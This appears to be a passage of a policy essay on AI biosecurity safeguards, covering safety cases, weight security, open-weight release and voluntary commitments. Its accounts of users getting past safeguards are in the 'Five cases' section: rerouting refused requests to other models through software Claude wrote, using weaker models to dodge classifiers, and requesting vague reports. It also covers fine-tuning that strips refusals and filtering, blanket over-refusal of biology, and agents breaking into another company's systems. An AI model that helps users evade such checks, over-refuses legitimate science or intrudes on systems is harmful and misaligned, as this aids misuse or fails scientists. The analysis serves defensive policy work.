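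Wrongful refusals also affect some users far more than others. If the published average rate is 0.05%, biology makes up 1% of all requests, and nearly all the wrongful refusals are in biology, then biologists face a rate of about 5%, a hundred times the average. An average over all traffic, which includes recipes and computer code, is therefore a poor guide to how often a virologist is wrongly refused.

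Fable 5 is the extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answers them instead. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for everyone else.

That was defensible as a temporary measure but would be a poor permanent one, because it withholds the best model from most of the people who could use it to develop treatments. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had developed a programme with the US government to give scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. It expected to open enrolment soon.

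### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Anthropic believed that no company had disclosed such evidence before. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

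The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The application made the researchers look like civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the software that redirected these requests, because the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

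In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models helped mainly with study design and clerical work such as data analysis.

The third case involved an account that resold Claude to more than a dozen customers. One of them had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the request.

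The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other drugs, but some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experienced researchers working on new compounds.

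CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* referred to "possible biological weapons development" in its headline, but Anthropic itself does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

### Why the cases do not settle intent

Each project has a plausible medical purpose. Knowing which changes help bird flu spread among mammals could let health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. A toxin that paralyses may also lead to a treatment for muscle spasms. The scientific question a classifier receives may be worded identically whether the purpose is medical or harmful.

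The circumstances are more informative than the questions, but each of the suspicious signs has an innocent explanation too. Military institutes also work on vaccines. Researchers may write vaguely about a project to protect unpublished results. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide his location to use Claude at all, whatever his research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

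Anthropic argues that capable attackers hide their purpose, so openly malicious requests tend to come from amateurs. It adds that researchers may not know the purpose themselves, as in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Both points are right, but it is dangerous to judge individuals by them, because a skilled attacker would also present an innocent-looking project, so no scientist could clear himself by presenting one. A company needs further evidence against a user, such as a false identity or a mismatch between the stated project and the work requested.

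In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. That rule was much easier to apply than one about purpose, but it would not have helped against the same research in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology abilities is through trusted access. This would stop most novices and anonymous resellers. It would be less effective against a state programme, whose scientists have genuine degrees and employers. Some Biopreparat researchers could have answered questions about their intentions truthfully and still passed vetting. Vetting mainly helps by linking the account to a name, an institution and a stated project, so the company can notice when the work changes and has somebody to ask about it.

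Vetting also burdens honest scientists. A large university can complete a long application more easily than a student or a small laboratory, and a scientist in an excluded country may have no way to apply. The company should therefore publish its criteria, decide quickly and explain any refusal.

Monitoring users after admission requires records. The operator in the first case used a service with zero data retention, under which nobody stores the conversations. Anthropic now counts data retention among the requirements for safe access to advanced biology, yet in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a system that stores the data under the customer's control was ready. Hospitals and companies have good reasons to want this privacy, but it removes evidence that investigators need and that a real-time classifier cannot fully replace. A reasonable compromise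 is to offer zero retention for ordinary work but not for the biology that only trusted users can access.

### Judging whether the safeguards are adequate

A company can show that its safeguards are adequate by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, which breaks a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse: an inability case, in which the company argues that the model cannot give dangerous help, and a control case, in which it accepts that the model can but argues that safeguards prevent this. In biology, Anthropic says it cannot rule out that its latest models would give meaningful help to sophisticated users, so it no longer has a convincing inability case for them and needs a control case.

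*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how to argue that a protected model does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. Much of the argument depends on time. A company might claim that attackers need weeks to find a new jailbreak, that it detects the jailbreak within days, that it then fixes the fault before anyone can finish a weapon, and that banned users cannot easily return. Each claim can be tested, and the first of Anthropic's five cases is strong evidence against the claim about banned users.

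Response time deserves as much attention as the number of failures. If testers or attackers find six serious failures a year and each stays open for 30 days, the model is exposed for up to 180 days. Closing each one in five days cuts the exposure to at most 30 days. The *Example Safety Case* uses one month as a placeholder for the time a developer needs to notice a growing risk and act on it. The figure is arbitrary, and a real safety case would need a measured one. Faster fixes protect better against attackers who need repeated help over months than against someone who needs only one answer.

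Outside testers should choose the questions, the people who attack the system and the standard for success. Anthropic has let the British and American government institutes test versions of its classifiers. This is better than relying on paid volunteers alone, since a bounty of $15,000 may not attract the most capable attackers. The testers should include biologists as well as people skilled at jailbreaks, because someone without training in biology may count a detailed but useless answer as a success.

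The evidence should also cover the harm that safeguards do to legitimate work. Practising biologists and chemists could write a few thousand ordinary questions, and the company could report for each field how many its system refuses or passes to a weaker model. It should also report how long vetted scientists wait for access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. This acknowledgment is important because a safety case is easy to write badly. A long document full of true statements about classifiers can still omit the one attack that works.

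### Requiring a technique or a result

A law could require a particular technique, such as classifiers on both prompts and answers. An inspector can easily check whether a company has them, and the company knows when it has complied. But a company could also comply by using classifiers that don't work.

Techniques also change faster than laws. If a legislature had copied the best published practice in early 2025, it would have required one classifier for prompts and a separate one for answers. By January 2026 Anthropic had a design that cost about one twenty-ninth as much to run and, as far as tests can show, was at least as hard to break. The law would have made companies keep the older design or run both.

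The alternative is to require a result and let the company choose how to reach it. For example, a regulator might allow no more than one serious failure per 100,000 attempts by qualified testers. Anthropic's newest design had one failure in 198,000 attempts, about half that rate, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 per 100,000. Even if testers found no failures, they would need about 300,000 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit. A company could also pass by hiring weak testers, which is another reason for outsiders to run the test.

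A rule that limits only failures would also pass a model that refuses every question about biology. The rule would need to limit wrongful refusals too, measured among scientists rather than all users. Otherwise it would push companies towards permanent over-refusal like that at the Fable 5 launch.

Before the midterm elections in November 2026, some American senators were discussing a looser rule of this kind, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz. It was a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent known catastrophic risks. Such a duty does not go out of date, but a company can't tell from it in advance which safeguards are enough. If a court decides that only after an attack, the duty has much the same weakness as liability, since the company may be unable to pay for the harm.

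The law should require a control case for any model whose developer cannot rule out dangerous abilities, and let a regulator set the required results in guidance that it can revise. A few procedures are stable enough to put in the statute. For example, companies should have to keep flagged biology conversations long enough to investigate them. They should also have to fix any serious failure by a deadline, or switch off the affected abilities until the failure is fixed.

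## Stolen weights, open-weight models and foreign developers

The classifiers, account checks and bans that protect a hosted model run on the developer's computers as separate programs. Someone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere without those programs.

Refusal training changes the weights, so it remains in any copy of them, but it is easy to undo. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently defeat earlier protections for open models within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights.

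Outsiders get the weights either by stealing them or because the developer publishes them. A thief may keep stolen weights secret, but anyone can download published ones, and nobody can take them back. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a hosted model can block it for all users the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. Licence terms add little protection, because someone planning mass murder has little reason to respect them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

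### Who might steal the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
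| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Insiders are hard to stop because some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs. A company can reduce the risk by giving few people access, requiring two people to approve any copy and limiting how fast data can leave the building. One terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, but if the only way out is a connection limited to one megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

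Level 3 is a sensible minimum for preventing misuse by terrorists and other small groups. Such groups are unlikely to break into a leading laboratory themselves, but they might buy weights from criminals or recruit an employee. States are far more capable, though a state that steals a model may guard it carefully. The danger to the public grows if the stolen copy leaks, and a company cannot count on a foreign government to prevent that.

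### Should weight security be voluntary?

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 23%. If four companies cut their own risk to 1% and the fifth does nothing, the chance is still almost 9%. If all five cut it to 1%, the chance falls to about 5%.

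The electricity industry had a similar problem, because one careless utility could endanger the whole grid. A RAND study of seven US security regimes, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), includes this case. A blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people and led the industry to adopt voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable by law in 2005.

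The best counterexample is the payment card industry, which wrote and enforced its own security standard without a statute. But card fraud costs that industry money, whereas most of the harm from a stolen frontier model could fall on people outside the AI industry. Some of the tools for checking compliance with the card standard also missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses received certificates.

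A legal duty can also be weak in practice. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of health-data investigators at the US health department fell by 30%, while breaches and complaints rose. Federal officials left their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and in 2023 they lost the power to enforce the plants' security rules because the statute expired.

Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards as the best option for security but also the most burdensome for industry. They could not establish which kind of regime works best, because companies publish little about their security. Still, the history gives good reason both to doubt that promises alone will protect the weakest company and to give any regulator enough inspectors and a duty to update its standards.

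Existing rules differ mainly in whether they specify which attackers a developer should defend against. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, and to follow that description. A company could comply by protecting its weights only against amateurs. The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to RAND's third security level.

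The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one already available for download. This makes sense if someone who stole the model would gain nothing, but a model can be weaker overall than the downloadable one and still be better at virology. The FRONTIER Act requires an outside judgment for very large developers. If that judgment covers weight security, the bill would go further than California's law, which lets the company choose its own security target.

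The law should require level 3 for any model whose developer cannot rule out dangerous abilities, and leave the individual controls to guidance. But few companies could meet level 5 alone, because it requires resisting a determined state. The government could help by testing their defences and vetting their staff, as Mitch and colleagues also suggest.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

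In a later letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, the company blamed operators linked to Alibaba for another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Companies could easily miss such a campaign if they examined each account separately, so they have to look for patterns across accounts.

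*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused developers. The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the open-weight model Kimi K3. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, and some details are odd. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

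The abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied include legal writing, mathematics and software engineering, but the agencies do not mention biology. Fable 5 was also a poor source of advanced biology, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Blocking dangerous answers therefore gives some protection against copying as well as direct misuse. The protection is incomplete, because a model that copies other abilities may reason better in general and can learn biology from ordinary papers.

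Anthropic argues that distilled copies of a model are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because distillation does not copy the classifiers and the copier can delete refusals from the training data. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Distillation also matters for catastrophic misuse only if it transfers or strengthens a dangerous ability.

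The three agencies recommend better detection, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altering answers is risky in science and medicine, because a researcher wrongly suspected of copying would receive wrong information without knowing it, which is worse than an open refusal. Sharing intelligence does not carry this risk, and a safety law could protect companies from legal trouble for doing it.

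### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models trail hosted ones, safeguards on hosted models give the public time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. More recently, Just Security reported that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That figure compares countries rather than open-weight and hosted models, but it is relevant because several Chinese developers publish their weights.

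Open models' average lag of seven months reflects general ability and can't be applied to biology. An open model's ability in biology depends on whether its developer removed biological texts from the training data or added more. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous abilities in a model that it released in May 2025, but it does not follow that open models reached the same level around December 2025. Results on hacking are no better a guide to a model's ability in biology.

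There is little public evidence on the biological ability of open-weight models from 2026. The small planning trial of Beam used Kimi K3 only as the baseline, so it cannot show how much more K3 helps than a search engine.

This gap would be fairly easy to close, because anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Government institutes could run the same biology tests on every leading open-weight model within weeks of its release, and follow up with a larger trial with human participants when the results are worrying. The results would come too late to stop that release, but they would show how much time is left before the next release.

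### Can a downloaded model stay ignorant?

Filtering material out of the training data protects a published model only until someone teaches it that material through further training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, and the resulting models had little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, with no visible loss in other subjects. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The filter's protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Protections that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

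Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as undoing "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After filtering of whole documents, restoring it took only 1.5 times as many.

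These ratios make filtering look stronger than it is because they compare it with very weak protections. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment are less than 0.1% of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing that filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text.

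Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. But up to 5,000 steps of further training on the missing sequences, about 1.3 billion tokens, almost entirely restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single AI chip and cost between $47 and $79.

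Restoring a model with 20 times as many parameters took about 50 times as much computing. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one in the study would cost roughly $20,000 to $30,000. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but a well-funded group could afford even that sum.

The attacker needs data and skill as well as money. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the right data may be unavailable and that some attackers cannot fine-tune a language model. Controlling the most dangerous biological data would therefore make filtering more durable. But one skilled person could restore the filtered knowledge to a model and publish the result, and a novice would then need neither the data nor the skill.

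Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous text helped, but no version withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers argue that someone who can look up the information already has it, so the model may add little. This is true of a single fact, but much less so of a plan that the model assembles from many papers.

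Filtering is cheap and does little harm to other abilities, so developers of open-weight models should use it for the most dangerous subjects. It does not justify publishing a model that would be dangerous if someone restored the missing knowledge. The experiments used small models and proxy tests, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

### The case for open release

Researchers need open weights to study many safety questions. An outsider cannot freely retrain a hosted model or examine its internal calculations to see whether a safeguard lasts. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could do this work.

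Openness also helps competition. A company without billions of dollars can build a product on a downloaded model and doesn't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or enter the same market. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, had nearly 150,000 open projects in generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They admit there is little direct evidence of the economic value of open-weight models, and they infer that value partly from the benefits of open-source software.

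Open-weight models also benefit defenders. A hospital can search its own network for weaknesses without sending patient records to another company, and a public health laboratory can keep working when its internet connection fails. Independence may matter most to governments, because a country that relies entirely on hosted American models has to accept American decisions about access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and US officials effectively limited the release of its strongest models in June 2026.

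These are strong reasons to publish most models, but much weaker reasons to publish the part of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because few companies, hospitals or ministries need that part. Vaccine researchers are the main exception, and many of them can use a hosted model through trusted access, though not if they are in excluded countries.

### Between free release and prohibition

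Özcan and colleagues propose using evidence about each model's safety to decide how open it should be. One way to do this is a staged release, in which the developer first hosts the model, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem appears. The first two stages expose faults while the developer can still decide not to publish. But hosted use without serious problems shows little about what people could do after fine-tuning the model, so the developer also has to test a version with its refusals removed.

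A useful test before publication would give skilled evaluators the weights, relevant data and a search tool, and let them combine fine-tuning with search, since the combination defeated every safeguard in the *Deep Ignorance* study. The evaluators should have a realistic budget, because a test that stops after $100 of fine-tuning is too weak if an attacker could spend $30,000. If the model then gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, the developer should not publish the weights.

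The law could also place duties on sites that distribute models. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, so checking all of them would be wasteful. But such sites could be required to ask for test results before accepting a model above a certain size or capability, and to remove versions that someone has retrained for weapons work. Determined users would find copies elsewhere, but removing a model from the main sites would reduce casual access, and the least skilled attackers may search least persistently.

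Governments can also keep foreign models out of their own systems. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. This may protect official data, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone from using a model to build a bioweapon, because they could still download it at home.

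A ban on all open-weight models above a compute threshold would be easy to enforce against domestic companies, but it would block many harmless models, and users could still download foreign ones. The restriction should apply only to models that fail the test described above and give more dangerous help than models already available. Models should also be compared with a fixed older baseline.

### Foreign developers

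A country can enforce its law against foreign companies that sell to its residents or have assets there by fining them or excluding them from its market. It has much less power over a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no local business. Once the weights are online, a ban on using them will do little to stop people who are planning an attack.

National law can still reduce what foreign developers obtain by requiring domestic companies to protect their weights and detect distillation. Control over computing capacity also gives a country influence. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Restricting chips may slow the training of new models, but it has no effect on weights already public. Defences that work whatever model an attacker uses,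 such as checks on DNA orders, are therefore essential.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous new abilities. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, but the framework is guidance and itself sets no penalty for developers who ignore it.

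The US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also reports that he described a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

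In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo said that such a channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

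An incident channel would be more useful for responding to an AI agent that attacks a hospital by accident than for preventing bioweapons attacks, because once someone has published a dangerous model, a warning comes too late to recall it. Shared tests would do more to prevent those attacks, especially if each country agreed to stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model that failed. Neither government has announced such an agreement.

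It would still be easier to verify than a limit on training, which a country can break in secret. When a developer publishes its weights, both governments can download the model and test it themselves. Each government also has a reason to comply, because an epidemic that began with either country's model could spread to both.

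## Voluntary commitments, standards and testing agreements

AI companies do a lot of safety work that no law requires. They will keep doing the work that helps them sell products, but the work that mainly protects people who aren't their customers depends on promises, which companies can change when keeping them becomes expensive.

### What companies do without a law

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on how the company meets its voluntary commitments, shows how varied these commitments can be. Anthropic pays outsiders who find security holes or ways around its classifiers. It is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and it requires suppliers that handle its data to undergo independent security audits. It lets the British and American governments test its models. It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research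 and sharing information about risks.

Much of this voluntary work pays for itself. A bank is more likely to buy from a company with a recognised security certificate, and a model that fails less often keeps more customers. Technical standards can also benefit the companies that create them. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software, and later gave it to a foundation. Anthropic still benefits when more tools use the protocol, because Claude can then do more.

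Companies have a stronger commercial reason to offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults, for some faults than for others. Customers want a company to fix a flaw that exposes their data, but few will notice a jailbreak that gets advice on pathogens. The incentive to share threat information also varies. A company gains from exchanging warnings about people who copy its models, but if it warns a rival about a suspicious biologist, it does the work while the rival and the public get the benefit.

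Government testing gives developers free advice from people with access to classified intelligence and some political goodwill, but it can also delay releases. Companies will probably keep offering early access as long as the delays are short and the testers cannot block a release.

### The main pledges

| Pledge | Main promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, including for biological risks; protect unreleased weights; share information about risks; encourage outsiders to report faults | No assigned body | No penalty |
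| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds for intolerable risk; stop work on a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | The company, which promises to be open with the public | No penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards at stated thresholds | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | No penalty, unless a law requires the company to follow the framework |
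| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats; set up an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem; no penalty |

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and the number of signatories later grew to 16. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to honor them until regulation covered much the same issues. Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, including some from outside the US.

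A company that breaks a public promise in the US still runs some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. But deception is hard to prove when the promise is vague. For example, a company that promised to "test for biological risks" has arguably kept its word even if it only ran a short multiple-choice benchmark.

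### How well companies score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

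A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights well and say nothing about it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company's security is good or bad, so the promise is worth little to them. Securing weights is also one of the commitments that matter most for preventing catastrophic misuse.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates what 12 companies promise in their frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores range from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best features of all 12 frameworks would reach 52%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

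The two kinds of score can conflict. If a company promises ten things and does six, its compliance is 60%. If it then deletes the four promises it broke, its compliance rises to 100% even though its conduct hasn't changed. Anyone who tracks compliance should also track changes to the promises.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most important such change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

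Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why the company changed its policy. The old policy had worked in some respects, since it pushed Anthropic to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly did not happen. Test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to achieve.

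The underlying problem is collective action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies must each decide whether to pause. Each pause costs the company $4 billion and prevents $10 billion in expected harm, of which $1 billion would have fallen on each of the five companies, through lawsuits and lost trust in AI, and $5 billion on the public. Whatever the others do, a company that pauses spends $4 billion to save itself $1 billion, so none pauses. Yet if all five paused, each would avoid $5 billion in harm and come out $1 billion ahead, and the public would avoid $25 billion.

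Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object to the change, which Transformer covered in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and a promise the company can drop at that point does not bind it. The new condition also depends on the company's own view of its lead, and because leading developers are rarely far apart, it may seldom require a pause. Other developers copied Anthropic's first policy, and they may copy the retreat too.

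In Anthropic's defence, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the company had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined and could have met the pledge in many ways. The new policy also adds a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It adds a roadmap of safety goals, but Anthropic calls these nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them.

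The change probably did not breach any law. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore limit the document that regulators enforce to cautious promises and put ambitious ones in a voluntary document, so readers of a safety framework need to know whether it is enforceable.

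Anthropic and its critics seem to agree that one company cannot be relied on to pause while its rivals continue, which is a reason for a rule that applies to every company. Companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused some training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it could decide for itself when to resume.

### Executive Order 14409

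President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and so before most customers get them. According to TechTarget, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

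The order calls for classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not cover biological or chemical capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". When the administration finished the framework in August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described it as a test of hacking.

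The cyber threshold may cover most of the general-purpose models that worry biologists, because the strongest models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. The order does not stop officials from asking about pathogens once they have access, but it does not require them to. A specialised biology model that is useless for hacking would not meet the threshold. Thirty days is enough time for benchmarks and red teaming, but not for a laboratory trial with novices.

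The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders cannot judge the criteria because the White House chose not to publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that decision on 4 August, the day companies went to Washington to review a draft. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

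It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules on who takes part, how long the review lasts and what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models, with the government still making the final decision.

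The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but this clause limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order. Other laws still apply, and in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had improved their security, as Forlini recounts. Developers deciding whether to join the "voluntary" review will remember that. The threat of such controls may make companies cooperate, but it doesn't make clear what they have to do to avoid them.

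### CAISI's agreements and biological testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under separate agreements with their developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

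These agreements fill part of the gap the executive order leaves. CAISI's announcement mentions only national security risks in general, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside hacking as the centre's main subjects. The public cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with biology, how thorough they were or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. Meta was not among the five companies.

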